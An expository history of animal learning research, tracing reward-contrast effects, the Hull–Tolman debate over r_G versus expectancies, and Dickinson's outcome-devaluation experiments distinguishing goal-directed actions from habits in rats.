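Amounts of food are easier to compare than kinds of food. In experiments published in 1942, Leo Crespi trained rats to run down a straight runway for different numbers of pellets, and they ran faster when they got more. He then gave only 16 pellets to rats that had been getting 64. They slowed down at once, and soon ran more slowly than rats normally ran for 16. Rats that went from 4 pellets to 16 sped up abruptly and ran faster than the normal speed for 16. In 1949 David Zeaman reported the same two effects in the time rats took to start running.

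Hull's 1943 theory could not easily explain such abrupt changes, because it held that reward size affected behaviour only through slowly growing habits. *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*, a textbook chapter, explains why the drop from 64 pellets to 16 was especially hard to account for. Hull held that habits never weaken, so a smaller reward could add less to a habit on each trial but could not make the rat run more slowly.

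The invented numbers below show the difference that incentive motivation, K, makes. In the 1943 columns, habit strength has a limit of 0.4 for 4 pellets, 0.6 for 16 and 0.8 for 64. If the limit rises, each trial closes a tenth of the gap between habit strength and the new limit. In the later theory, every rat has a habit strength of 0.9 and a drive of 1, and K is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, depending on the number of pellets.

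| Pellets | 1943: habit before the switch | 1943: habit three trials later | With K: reaction potential before | With K: reaction potential after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, then 16 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 16 throughout | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 64, then 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

K can change as soon as the rat has found the new reward, so Hull's later theory can explain why Crespi's rats changed speed so quickly. It doesn't explain why they overshot, because all three rats in the last column have the same reaction potential, and Crespi's rats went past that level. The textbook chapter nevertheless concludes that the revised formula can handle Crespi's effects in both directions.

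Spence's account of K has a further difficulty. In this account, K depends on how strongly the runway evokes r_G, the fragment of eating that occurs before the goal. One or two small meals must therefore be enough to weaken a reaction that many large meals have built. This is possible, but it requires r_G to change much faster than habits do.

### Depression and elation

Psychologists call these overshoots incentive contrast. In negative contrast, an animal switched to a small reward performs worse than one that has always received it. In positive contrast, an animal switched to a large reward performs better than one that has always received it. Crespi called these effects "depression" and "elation", but he measured running speed, which is poor evidence of a rat's mood.

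Negative contrast in rats was easy to reproduce, but positive contrast was not, and Di Lollo and Lumsden (1962), in *The Crespi Effect*, criticised the original evidence for it. Crespi compared the switched rats' speed with the speed that rats running for 16 pellets had reached earlier. He had no group that kept running for 16 pellets while the other rats were switched. Zeaman's design had the same weakness.

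The missing group matters because rats get faster with practice. Wheeler reports that Spence argued in 1956 that neither Crespi nor Zeaman had trained the rats long enough for their speed to level off. A rat switched from 4 pellets to 16 might therefore have run faster partly because of the extra practice. Spence found negative contrast but no positive contrast. His objection does not weaken the evidence for negative contrast, since extra practice should make a rat faster.

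Crespi's and Zeaman's rats had also received the larger reward before they were returned to it. Many of the later studies that found "elation" used rats with this kind of history, so some of the effect may depend on having lost the large reward and regained it.

Two reviews in 1968 treated negative contrast as well established and positive contrast as rare. By the early 1980s, however, positive contrast looked reliable under the right conditions. It appeared more readily in a long runway, or when the rats always had to wait for their food. Both conditions may help by leaving the rats room to run faster when the reward improves. Positive contrast also appeared in how much rats drank when experimenters changed the sweetness of a solution.

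Contrast can also occur without a switch. In *Magnitude of reward in selective learning*, ten rats ran for 20 milligrams of food on some trials and 97 on others, depending on the cue. They ran more slowly for the small reward than rats that always got 20 milligrams, and faster for the large one than rats that always got 97. Over 300 trials, the speeds of the two groups with constant rewards drew closer together. If reward size acted only through K, the gap between them should have remained.

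### Amsel's frustration

Abram Amsel, a student of Spence's, explained negative contrast within S-R theory. In his account, r_G becomes strong in a runway that has often led to a large meal. If the rat then finds little or no food, it reacts with what Amsel called frustration. He considered this an unlearned response to missing an anticipated reward, much as flinching is an unlearned response to pain.

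Part of the frustration response, like part of the eating response, can occur before the rat reaches the goal. After a few disappointments, the sight of the runway evokes mild frustration, and the resulting sensations tend to make the rat stop or turn away. It therefore runs more slowly than a rat that has always had the small reward and so is not frustrated by it. As r_G shrinks to fit the small meal, the frustration fades and the rat regains its speed. This agrees with the usual course of negative contrast. *Reward magnitude shifts* notes that after relatively few trials, rats switched to a small reward run as fast as rats trained only with that reward.

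Amsel's explanation resembles an older answer to the question of how a reward can affect a response that is already over. The psychologist Hollingworth, whom Postman quotes, argued that a burned child avoids fire because the flame has become "flame plus fear", not because the pain has altered an earlier movement. In Amsel's account, the runway similarly becomes the runway plus frustration for the rat.

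Amsel and Jacqueline Roussel looked for frustration directly in 1952, using two runways in a row. A hungry rat ran down the first to a goal box and ate, and then a door opened to a second runway with more food at the end. Once the rats had learned this, the experimenters sometimes left the first goal box empty, and on those trials the rats ran down the second runway faster. In 1959 Allan Wagner tested whether they ran faster only because missing a meal had left them hungrier. He included rats that had never found food in the first box. These rats had also not eaten when they entered the second runway, but they ran more slowly than the rats that had missed a usual meal.

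Frustration speeds rats up in one experiment and slows them down in another. In Amsel's theory, this is because frustration that has just occurred energises whatever the rat does next, while anticipating frustration interferes with running towards the place where it happened. The theory also explains why rats that have found food on only some trials run for longer in extinction than rats that have always found it. They have often felt the beginnings of frustration, kept running and been fed, so these sensations have become a stimulus for running.

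Drug experiments gave Amsel mixed support. Roberts and Pixley, in *The effect of chlorpromazine on the depression effect*, reasoned that if rats slow down because they are upset, a tranquilliser should reduce the slowing. The drug affected how the rats ran before the switch to a smaller reward, but afterwards they slowed down as much as undrugged rats. In later experiments with sweet solutions, the sedative amobarbital reduced contrast. Chlorpromazine's failure is only modest evidence against Amsel, because a drug can calm rats in one respect without removing every effect of a disappointing meal.

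E. J. Capaldi offered a different S-R explanation that doesn't involve anticipation. When a rat starts to run, it still has some trace or memory of its last meal, and this trace is part of the situation in which it has learned to run. After many large meals, running is connected to the trace of a large meal. A small meal leaves a different trace, which prompts running less strongly. A switch to a larger reward also changes the trace, so it too should make a rat run a little worse, which may help explain why positive contrast was harder to find.

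Papini writes in *Diversity of Adjustments to Reward Downshifts in Vertebrates* that most of the reliable evidence on reward cuts comes from mammals, particularly rats. Goldfish can behave differently. In 1967 Lowes and Bitterman found that goldfish kept responding as quickly as before when a large ration of worms became a small one, as Hull's 1943 theory predicts. A mechanism that only strengthens responses may therefore be a fair description of some animals or tasks, even if it fails for rats in a runway.

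### A different reward for each correct answer

A rat that expects only "something good" could still show contrast when the amount changes, because a small reward is less good than a large one. In 1970 Milton Trapold used a different method to test whether rats expect particular outcomes. He trained rats to press one lever after a tone and another after a series of clicks. For some rats, the correct press after one sound produced a food pellet and the correct press after the other produced sugar solution. The other rats got the same reward for both. The rats that got a different reward for each correct press learned faster and became more accurate. Psychologists call this the differential-outcomes effect.

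Suppose a rat must press the left lever after a tone and the right lever after clicks. If both levers earn pellets, the rat comes to expect pellets after either sound, and that expectation cannot help it choose. If the left lever earns pellets and the right earns sugar, the rat comes to expect pellets after the tone and sugar after the clicks, so it can use both the sound and the expected food as cues. An expectation of "something good" would not help in this way, because it would be the same after both sounds.

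In a second experiment, Trapold paired each sound with one of the foods before the rats learned to use the levers. The rats then learned faster if each sound stayed paired with the same food than if he swapped the foods. They must have learned which food went with which sound before they had to choose a lever.

Rats might like one of the foods better. They would then need only a strong expectation of something good after one sound and a weak one after the other, and K could provide that. P. M. Fedorchak and Robert Bolles met this objection in 1986 by giving thirsty rats water for both correct responses and flashing a light with the water for only one of them. Although the light was neither food nor drink, these rats did better than rats without this difference in outcomes.

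This result is also hard to explain with r_G, at least if r_G is a movement of the mouth. Rats might chew faintly when they expect pellets and lick when they expect sugar, but they drink water in the same way with or without a flashing light. A Hullian would have to rely on Hull's suggestion that even a pattern of light may evoke its own hidden reaction.

Trapold's results can, however, be explained without assuming that the rat knows what each lever produces. In his explanation, the tone makes the rat expect pellets, and this expectation works as a stimulus. Because the rat has been rewarded for pressing the left lever while expecting pellets, the expectation becomes connected to pressing left. This is Hull's mechanism with a more specific s_G.

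### Expecting a reward and acting on the expectation

An animal can expect a reward without acting because of that expectation. A rat might run down an alley purely from habit and still expect a large meal at the end, because it has often found one there. If it finds a small meal instead, it may search the goal box or refuse to eat, but it would have run just as fast without the expectation.

In 1976, Charles Flaherty and Michael Caprio found signs that weakening a reward can affect drinking and running differently. They let rats run down a runway to drink a 32 per cent sugar solution, then weakened it to 4 per cent. The rats then drank less than rats that had always had the weak solution, so the earlier sweetness still affected them, but they did not run more slowly than those rats. Other experimenters who weakened liquid rewards also mostly failed to find this contrast effect in running,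 although they could readily find it in drinking.

Rats that slow down, as Elliott's and Crespi's did, do so after reaching the goal and finding the poorer reward there. The disappointment may then have changed how they respond to the maze or runway, as Amsel supposed. To show that a rat acts because of the outcome it expects, experimenters need to devalue the outcome and then test the rat in extinction.

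## Why two decades of experiments did not settle the dispute

Tolman had tried something close to this test by 1934. He gave rats an electric shock in a box where they had been finding food, then put them back at the start of the maze to see whether they would still take the path to that box. When he presented the experiment in New York that September, the next speaker, Hull's young ally Neal Miller, derived the same kind of behaviour from conditioning.

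### New York, September 1934

Gondra reports in *Hull frente a Tolman* (2002) that Hull welcomed *Purposive Behavior* when he read it in January 1932, but that Tolman's attacks on conditioning theory over the next two years annoyed him. In one attack, Tolman asked how responses near the goal could become more strongly conditioned than earlier ones, as Hull's principle held, unless the rat was somehow sensitive to being near the goal. Hull wrote in his notebook that one might as well credit a projectile with knowing where the earth is because it follows a parabola.

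In August 1934 Hull suggested to William Lepley, a former student, that he organise a round table on learning at the American Psychological Association's meeting at Columbia University. Hull wanted to confront Tolman with the objection that he had an elaborate terminology but no theory. Hull thought that even if Tolman's experiments refuted him, they could not support Tolman's system, because nobody could deduce anything from that system. The two sides argued for about three hours on 6 September in front of a small group of observers. Hull wrote afterwards that Tolman had been frank and good-natured, and had practically admitted that he had never tried to deduce anything logically from his system. This account comes from Hull's letters, so Tolman may have remembered the meeting differently.

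The next morning Tolman described a T-maze with its food boxes hidden behind screens. After the rats had learned the shorter path to food, he carried them to the food box and shocked them there. Most then avoided that path. Tolman did not understand how conditioning could explain this, because the rats could not see the alleys when they were shocked or the box while they were learning the path.

Miller's answer was r_G, a fragment of the eating response. If the alleys already evoke this fragment, the rat also makes it, and feels itself making it, while eating in the box. A shock at that moment conditions fear to the feeling. When the fragment occurs again in the alley, the feeling evokes the fear.

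To test this, Miller built two devices that required very different movements. A rat had to climb into one and twist sharply to the right to eat, and enter the other and twist to the left to drink. He trained seven rats to run down an alley to the food device, then taught them to use both devices away from the alley. He then shocked three of them while they were eating and four in the water device. Afterward, the three shocked while eating ran much worse in the alley than the other four.

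### One finding, two explanations

Miller had started from an experiment that seemed to go against Tolman, and that Tolman himself had mentioned in 1933. Rats that had been shocked in the food box kept running to it. Miller thought these rats had failed to transfer their fear because eating from an ordinary box doesn't involve a very distinctive movement.

Honzik and Tolman repeated the shock experiment in 1935 with four groups of rats. One group could see the whole maze, a small screen partly blocked the second group's view, a larger screen partly blocked the third group's view, and the fourth group could not see the layout at all. Both theories can explain the results from all four groups.

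| Experiment | After the shock | Explanation by expectancy | Explanation by r_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned by Tolman in 1933 | The rats kept running to the box | They had not grasped how the path and the box were related | The fragment of eating was not distinctive enough to carry the fear |
| Tolman's T-maze, 1934 | Most rats avoided the path | They knew where the path led | The path evoked the fragment, and with it the fear |
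| Honzik and Tolman's screens | Success rates of 53, 40, 29 and 0 per cent as the view got worse | The screens hid the spatial relations | The screens hid the cues that evoke the fragment |

Honzik and Tolman explained the effect of the screens by expectancies, and argued that r_G predicted the opposite result. They reasoned that internal sensations should stand out more when there is less to see, as they do for a person walking in the dark, so the rats behind the large screen should have done better. But a Hullian could reply that cues must evoke r_G, so a rat that cannot see them will not begin to chew and will have no chewing sensations to notice. Whether the result counts against Hull therefore depends on how much the screens weaken r_G and how much they make its sensations stand out, and nobody had measured either.

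The expectancy explanation of the 1933 failure has the same fault. If rats that avoid the box have perceived a spatial relation and rats that run to it have not, the theory fits any result unless the experimenter can tell beforehand which rats will perceive the relation.

In his own presidential address, published in 1938, Tolman complained that one could invent diagrams like Hull's to explain almost any behaviour. He added that he was always on the point of accepting them because they were so ingenious.

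### Hull's proposal for settling arguments

Three months after the New York meeting, in *The Conflicting Psychologies of Learning*, Hull (1935) proposed a way to end such disagreements. He counted at least a dozen rival psychologies and observed that if all of them disagreed on a point, at least eleven had to be wrong. He asked theorists to state their postulates clearly, deduce theorems from them step by step, make the theorems specific enough to test, and then run the experiments, including new ones. They could start from any postulates they liked, and he explicitly included sign-gestalt postulates.

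Hull also attacked what he called the anthropomorphic fallacy, in which a prediction really depends on the thought "If I were a rat". He agreed that this was a useful way to guess what a rat would do, but argued that a correct guess should count in favour of the psychologist's intuition, not the theory. Tolman later said that he fully intended to keep imagining himself as a rat, because it gave him ideas for rules that he could then test.

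Hull's example was a small system about memorising lists of nonsense syllables, in which inhibition builds up in the middle of the list. He deduced that people who have partly learned a list should know its middle better after a short rest than when they stopped practising, and an experiment confirmed this. He also deduced that caffeine, which he assumed to slow the build-up of inhibition, would make the middle of a list less difficult compared with the ends. When he tested this, the middle was slightly harder with caffeine.

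Hull reported this failure with some pride, because few psychological theories made predictions definite enough to be proved wrong. He blamed the postulate about caffeine. But he acknowledged that a failed prediction casts doubt on every postulate used to derive it, and that a theorist may revise any of them if the revised system fits both the old and the new results.

In the caffeine case, one assumption was the obvious one to doubt, and Hull could give it up without losing anything important. In the maze experiments, many assumptions could have been wrong. To predict that unfed rats will learn nothing, a Hullian has to assume that reinforcement is necessary for learning, that nothing in the maze apart from food is reinforcing, and that a larger reward works by building a stronger habit. When the rats did learn, Hull's followers could keep the first assumption and give up either of the others.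 They gave up both, finding small rewards in the maze other than food and attributing the effect of reward size to K instead of habit.

Tolman had even more freedom, because he had no fixed rule for how knowledge led to action and did not specify how much a rat would notice. If a rat failed to use its knowledge, he could say it lacked a motive or had acquired too narrow a map. MacCorquodale and Meehl supplied a rule in the 1950s, after most of the experiments had been done.

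Psychologists came to disagree more about experimental results as the dispute went on, although Hull had assumed that they mostly agreed about results and disagreed only about theory. Thistlethwaite reviewed studies of latent learning that contradicted one another, and Restle explained the conflicting results on place and turn learning by differences in the available cues. Whether the food was wet or dry, where a lamp stood, or how an end box looked might change what rats did. Each side could therefore attribute an unfavorable result to the procedure, sometimes correctly.

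Hull also expected that successful rival theories would differ only in terminology. By the 1950s this was partly happening. Hullians had proposed an internal event that preceded food and guided the rat towards it, and Tolman's sympathisers had proposed an equation that multiplied what the rat had learned by its motivation. As the theories converged, it became harder to find a maze for which they predicted different behaviour.

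### Was there a real question?

Howard Kendler, who had run some of the latent-learning experiments, argued in 1952 that the question "what is learned?" was a theoretical blind alley. In his view, "S-R connection" and "cognitive map" are only shorthand for relations between what an experimenter does to an animal and what the animal then does, so anyone who asks which of them the rat has really acquired is mistaking the shorthand for a real thing. Spence had made a similar argument in 1950, when he called the comparison of switchboards with map control rooms "entirely beside the point".

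Kendler is right about any two theories that predict the same behaviour in every situation. But an S-R connection that contains no outcome should produce different behaviour from knowledge about an outcome when the animal stops wanting that outcome. Donald Campbell made a similar argument in reply to Kendler in 1954. He thought an experimenter could give the question a definite meaning by changing the situation after training and seeing which feature of the behaviour stayed the same, as in the plus-maze probe trial.

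Kendler's argument also depends on what theorists mean by their terms. Tolman introduced the intervening variable, and many readers took him to mean the kind of shorthand Kendler described. Amundson (1983), in *E. C. Tolman and the Intervening Variable*, argues that behaviourists and their opponents both misread him. On Amundson's account, Tolman was a realist who believed that the states his theory described actually existed in the animal. If so, he and Hull could disagree about a matter of fact even where their predictions coincided. Delmore, who treats the maps as a psychologist's tool, would not accept this reading of the 1948 article. The experimental question remains on either reading, since it concerns what the rat will do.

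Skinner had a different reason for wanting psychologists to stop asking such questions. In *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* (1950), he objected to explaining behaviour by events at another level, whether in the nervous system, in the mind or in a set of postulates. He argued that most theories are eventually overthrown and that much of the research designed to test them is then worthless. He also thought the maze was a poor instrument. The rate at which a pigeon pecks a key shows continuous change in one animal, but errors averaged over a group do not.

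One of his examples concerned the idea that responding builds up inhibition, and that harder responses build up more. An experimenter put a pigeon in a jacket that left only its head and neck free, then moved the key to different distances while the bird was pecking for occasional food. The bird changed its rate immediately, whereas inhibition left over from a hard reach should have kept it pecking slowly for a while after the key came closer.

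This is good evidence against that kind of inhibition, but the experiment is interesting largely because a theory of inhibition gave people a reason to care what happened in the moments after the key moved. Ritchie likewise credits Tolman's experiments with exposing ambiguities in the belief that learning requires reward, which is useful even if none of them proved the belief false. Skinner's stronger point was that theories can distract experimenters from variables they could manipulate. For years both sides changed the maze, the rats' hunger and the size of the meal, but hardly anyone changed how much a rat wanted a particular food.

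*On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, Meehl's 1950 paper, addressed a narrower complaint, that Hull's side could not be proved wrong because it called anything that produced learning a reinforcer. Meehl imagined a Martian watching a rat that learns to turn right in a T-maze. Turning right brings the rat nearer to a green wall, the North Pole and a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time and discovers that only the seeds matter. It then finds that seeds also strengthen lever-pressing, chain-pulling and nearly everything else a rat can learn to do.

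Under what Meehl called the weak law of effect, whatever reinforces one learnable response will reinforce the others. The strong law adds that learning never strengthens a response without such a reinforcer. Either law could be false, so neither is circular. A Hullian can legitimately claim that leaving the maze rewarded Blodgett's rats if leaving a maze can also be shown to strengthen some other response. The claim explains nothing if the only evidence for the reward is that the rats learned the maze.

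This answers the charge of circularity, but in practice a reward may be large enough to teach a rat something over many runs and still too small for anyone to detect in another task. Neither law specifies what the rat learns. Sunflower seeds could strengthen a connection to turning right or an expectation of seeds on the right, and the Martian would see the same thing in either case.

### Two near misses

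Miller's experiment and Tolman and Gleitman's, published in 1949, differed from most maze studies because the experimenters changed the value of a goal while the rat was away from the path that led to it. When the rats later behaved differently, the shock could not have directly punished running or turning, because the rats had been doing neither when they felt it.

Miller designed his devices so that r_G would predict the result, but expectancy theory predicts it too, because a rat that knows the alley leads to a dangerous device should slow down. The comparison with rats shocked in the water device makes it unlikely that shock had simply made all the rats timid. But seven rats is a small sample, and they had only one way to run. The alley may have become frightening through its association with the food device, whether or not the rats knew what their running produced.

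Tolman and Gleitman's rats could turn either way, and nearly all avoided the side with the shock box. Explaining this with r_G takes a further assumption, because both boxes had contained food and the rat could not use faint chewing to distinguish the sides. A Hullian has to suppose that each box also evoked its own reaction, perhaps a way of looking or crouching, and that during training this reaction spread back to the arm in front of the box. On this account, the shock attached fear to the sensations of the reaction evoked by the shock box. At the junction, the sight of the arm leading to that box brought on the reaction, then the fear, and the rat turned the other way.

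Nobody had observed these reactions, but Hull had already allowed for hidden ones. The avoidance can also be explained without r_G. Each turn led to a different place, so a rat that associated one arm with the shock box could avoid that arm without knowing anything about the consequences of turning.

### What a decisive test needs

To remove that last possibility, an experimenter has to give the animal two actions in the same setting, such as pushing a single rod left for sucrose and right for grain. The rat sees the same rod and walls whichever way it pushes. The second outcome also serves as a control within the same animal, because a rat that is merely ill, frightened or full should work less for both.

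The experimenter then has to devalue one outcome while neither action is available, and test the animal in extinction. Shocking a rat in a goal box is a poor way to devalue food because it makes the rat fear the place and may leave the food as desirable as before. Pairing the food with illness, or feeding the rat a large meal of it, lowers its value more directly.

Even then, how the rat learned the actions matters. Suppose it pushes left for sucrose in the mornings and right for grain in the afternoons. It will make the sucrose fragment of r_G whenever it pushes left, so reinforcement can connect the sensations of that fragment to the left push. If the rat later loses its taste for sucrose, the fragment weakens and the rat pushes left less. Mixing the two actions within each session makes this stimulus-response explanation much harder to defend, because the setting then evokes both fragments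 together and neither becomes specially connected to one push.

Experimenters combined most of these features only in the 1980s. A Hullian could still say that the first slight movement to the left evokes the sucrose fragment, which now stops the movement because sucrose has become unpleasant. But on that account, starting an action evokes something specific to its outcome, and whether the animal continues depends on the outcome's current value, so r_G again differs little from an expectancy.

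## Devaluation experiments and the evidence for actions and habits

The earliest lever-press experiments to devalue a food and then test rats in extinction seemed to favour Hull. Three studies published between 1974 and 1980 found that rats kept pressing a lever that had produced a food they now disliked, as they would if they had learned only S-R connections. Any knowledge they had of what pressing produced had no visible effect.

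Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, point out that all these studies used a variable-interval schedule, on which food becomes available after a delay that varies around an average, and the next press collects it. Presses during the delay earn nothing. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, at Cambridge, instead used a variable-ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of producing food, and got a different result.

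### Sugar, grain and illness

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats sugar pellets and grain pellets. Each rat had to press a lever for one food and got the other free. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and in strict alternation within each session in another.

The experimenters then removed the lever. They let each rat eat one of the foods, then made the rat ill with an injection of lithium chloride, and repeated this until it refused that food. Half the rats acquired an aversion to the food they had pressed for, and the other half, the control group, to the free food. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever and tested both groups in extinction.

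In both experiments, rats pressed less than the control rats if they had an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing. Later tests with food available again confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The control group makes this much better evidence than a simple drop in pressing. The control rats had also been ill and had also come to dislike a food they used to eat in the chamber. If illness had made the rats timid or the chamber unpleasant, both groups should have pressed less. The difference between the groups must come from something that connected pressing, or the lever, with one particular food.

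The rats may still have been avoiding the lever because they associated it with a food that now disgusted them. Because the foods alternated, r_G, the fragment of eating that occurs before the food arrives, might also explain the result. A rat that had just eaten free grain could have learned that sugar came next, and so made the fragment specific to sugar while it pressed.

### Two actions and two foods

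Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats to perform two actions, each earning a different food. They then paired one of the foods with illness and let the rats choose between the actions in extinction. Eder and Dignath (2019) write in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* that the rats cut back only on the action that had earned the food paired with illness.

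This is a problem for r_G if the rat performs both actions in every session, because the chamber then evokes the fragments for both foods during either action. In the table, pressing a lever earns sucrose and pulling a chain earns grain. The sensations from each fragment add 0.3, a made-up value, to the tendency to perform each action.

| | Pressing, which earned sucrose | Pulling, which earned grain |
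|---|---|---|
| Before devaluation | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sucrose devalued, if the chamber evokes r_G | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sucrose devalued, if the rat knows what each action earns | 0 | 0.6 |

Losing the sucrose fragment weakens both actions equally, which is not what happened to Colwill and Rescorla's rats.

A Hullian can answer that the lever evokes the sucrose fragment and the chain evokes the grain fragment. A later experiment by Colwill and Rescorla, described by Turner and Balleine (2023) in *Stimulus control of habits*, makes this harder to maintain. During one signal, the first action earned one food and the second action earned the other. During a second signal, each action earned the opposite food. Each action and each signal was therefore paired equally often with both foods. After the experimenters devalued one food, the rats used the signal to choose the action that would have earned the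 other food.

The rats could not predict which food was coming by using the lever or the signal alone. A Hullian would have to assume that each combination of signal and action evokes its own fragment of the eating response (r_G), which again makes r_G hard to distinguish from an expectancy.

Dickinson's group also used a single pole that rats pushed left for one food and right for another. Making one food less attractive reduced pushes in the direction that had earned it. An association between the pole and a food cannot easily explain this result.

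### Free food

Another test of action-outcome knowledge is contingency degradation, in which experimenters give the animal the same food just as readily when it does nothing.

In 1980 Lynn Hammond divided each session into one-second intervals. A rat's first press in any interval had a fixed chance of producing a reward, and Hammond varied the chance of a free reward at the end of each interval without a press. When the two chances were equal, the rats' pressing fell to a low rate.

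This fits an action-outcome association, but a rat that spends a lot of time collecting and eating free food also has less time to press. The free food might also reinforce competing responses such as grooming. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson therefore varied the kind of free food in an experiment published in 1998. Hungry rats first learned to press for one food, and each press had a 1 in 20 chance of producing it. The experimenters then added free food, with a 1 in 20 chance of delivery in every second without a press. Some rats got the same food they were pressing for, and others got a different one.

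Both kinds of free food take time to eat, and both can reinforce grooming. But the rats pressed more when the free food differed from the food they earned by pressing. In that case pressing still gained them something, because it was the only way to get the earned food.

### Finding out what a food is now worth

A rat that has felt ill after drinking sucrose may not learn that it no longer likes sucrose until it tastes it again. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose in a single session, and the experimenters then made them ill. In the next extinction test, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted sucrose again after the illness. If sucrose had simply become a signal for illness, they should have pressed less even without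 tasting it again.

According to Balleine and colleagues, the illness changes how sucrose will taste, but the rat has to taste it to learn this. They call this process incentive learning. The rat then combines its knowledge that pressing produces sucrose with what it has learned about how good sucrose is.

Hunger works in a similar way. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then made them less hungry. This had no detectable effect on pressing in extinction unless the rats had already eaten the pellets while not hungry. The result is hard to reconcile with either Hull's equation or MacCorquodale and Meehl's, since both predict that a less hungry rat will press less at once. It also means that a full rat that stops pressing has usually already learned something about eating when full.

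Rescorla questioned whether incentive learning is necessary. His rats pressed a lever and pulled a chain, one for pellets and the other for sucrose, and he paired one food with illness once. The rats did not taste that food again before the test, yet they performed less of the action that had earned it.

Balleine and colleagues replied that the rats' distance from the food matters. In their chambers, a rat that had pressed the lever still had to push open a panel to reach the food tray. After a single illness, and without tasting the food again, the rats pushed the panel less but did not press the lever less. Rescorla's chambers had no panel, so the lever and chain were closer to the food.

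To test this explanation, they trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. After their only session with sucrose, some rats became ill immediately and others became ill six hours later, a delay that should have left the sucrose as attractive as before. In extinction the next day, the immediate-illness group performed the last action less than the other rats but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, all the rats became ill immediately. Tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action but did not affect the last.

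The action nearest the food seems to depend partly on a Pavlovian process that doesn't require incentive learning. So if devaluation reduces a single response made right beside the food tray, that is weaker evidence of action-outcome knowledge than if it reduces one of two responses made at the same distance from the tray.

### How practice and schedules produce habits

Adams soon found a condition in which rats behaved more as Hull and Thorndike would have expected. In experiments published in 1982, he gave some rats 100 reinforced lever presses and others 500 before pairing the food with illness. In extinction, the rats with 100 reinforced presses then pressed less, while those with 500 went on pressing. With enough practice, a response that had depended on the food's value had apparently become a habit.

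Such a habit fits Thorndike's idea of a connection better than it fits Hull's later theory. Spence tied K, the motivating effect of the expected reward, to r_G. If a devalued food no longer evokes a vigorous r_G, K should fall, so even a rat with a strong S-R connection should press less.

The kind of schedule matters too. On a ratio schedule, a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much food. On an interval schedule, it gets hardly any more, because most of the extra presses come before food is available. For the interval schedule, Perez and Dickinson give the approximate formula

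food rate = B / (tB + a)

where B is the rate of pressing, t is the average interval and a is a constant that depends on the experiment. The table uses an average interval of one minute and sets a at 1, for illustration.

| Presses per minute | Pellets per minute, ratio schedule (1 in 20) | Pellets per minute, interval schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 0.98 |

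In 1983 Dickinson and his colleagues tested whether this difference could explain the early failures. They matched rats on the two schedules so that each press had the same chance of producing food. Devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not in the interval-trained ones. The result was the same when they matched the amount of food per minute instead. Neither the chance of food per press nor the rate of food can therefore explain the difference between the groups, which later experiments have reproduced many times.

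Dickinson proposed that an animal learns what its action produces by experiencing the rate of reward change as its own rate of responding changes. An interval schedule provides little of this experience. Long practice on a ratio schedule may have the same effect, because a well-trained rat presses so steadily that it seldom experiences what happens when it doesn't press.

People's beliefs about cause and effect follow a similar pattern. In 2001 Phil Reed had people press a space bar in an imaginary investment task. They judged pressing to be more effective under a ratio schedule than under an interval schedule, even when he matched how often presses succeeded.

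Delaying the food also weakens the rat's knowledge of what its action does. In a 2019 study, Urcelay and Jonkman found that rats pressed less after the food lost its value if it had arrived immediately after a press, but not if it had arrived 20 seconds later.

### Dickinson's two processes

Devaluation rarely stopped the rats from pressing the lever altogether. Adams and Dickinson's rats, for example, pressed less for the food that had made them ill, but they still pressed. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, a set of philosophy course notes, discusses a passage in which Dickinson recalled that he and his colleagues suspected the remaining presses were habitual. A rat can have both an S-R connection and knowledge of the outcome, so the same lever press can depend on both.

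In *Actions and Habits* (1985), Dickinson concluded more generally that "the same activity can be either an action or a habit" depending on training. By a habit he meant a response that an S-R connection triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. On this view, rats can learn to expect outcomes, as Tolman held, and can come to respond out of habit after enough practice, as Hull held, but neither account explains everything.

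Perez and Dickinson later expressed the idea as a sum:

strength of the response = (I × g) + h

Here g is the goal-directed strength, h is the habit strength, and I is 1 if the animal wants the outcome and 0 if it does not. Suppose a ratio-trained rat has a g of 0.4 and an h of 0.3, while an interval-trained rat has a g of 0 and the same h. Devaluation reduces the first rat's response strength from 0.7 to 0.3 and leaves the second rat's at 0.3. Similarly, in the 1983 experiment, the ratio-trained rats' responding fell to about the level of the interval-trained rats'.

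Eder and Dignath doubt that the remaining presses must be habits. Rats may press to check whether the lever still produces nothing, or because they still like the food to some degree. An illness treatment can easily be incomplete, since a rat may start refusing the food before its dislike has fully developed. The sum leaves this possibility out because it sets the value of a devalued food at exactly zero.

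The two processes also help to explain extinction. Rescorla trained rats on two responses with different foods, then extinguished one response by withholding its food. He then restored that response with a third food and tested the effect of devaluing one of the original foods. Devaluation reduced the extinguished response about as much as the other. The rats had stopped responding during extinction but still remembered which food the response had produced. In Perez and Dickinson's model, the goal-directed strength g stays the same while the habit strength h becomes negative, so an inhibitory habit suppresses the action even though the animal still remembers its outcome.

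### Long practice without a habit

A rat can practise an action extensively without forming a habit. In *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, Colwill and Rescorla (1985) found that rats trained with two actions and two foods still adjusted to devaluation after far more practice than they needed to learn the actions.

In 2010 Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson compared this kind of training with training on one lever. One group of rats could press either of two levers, one for grain pellets and the other for sugar solution. Another group had one lever, which produced one food, and got the other food free. Both groups trained on interval schedules for 20 sessions. The rats trained with one lever then ignored devaluation, while the rats trained with two levers pressed less for the devalued food. They did so even when the test chamber contained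 only one lever, so the difference came from their training and did not depend on having a choice during the test.

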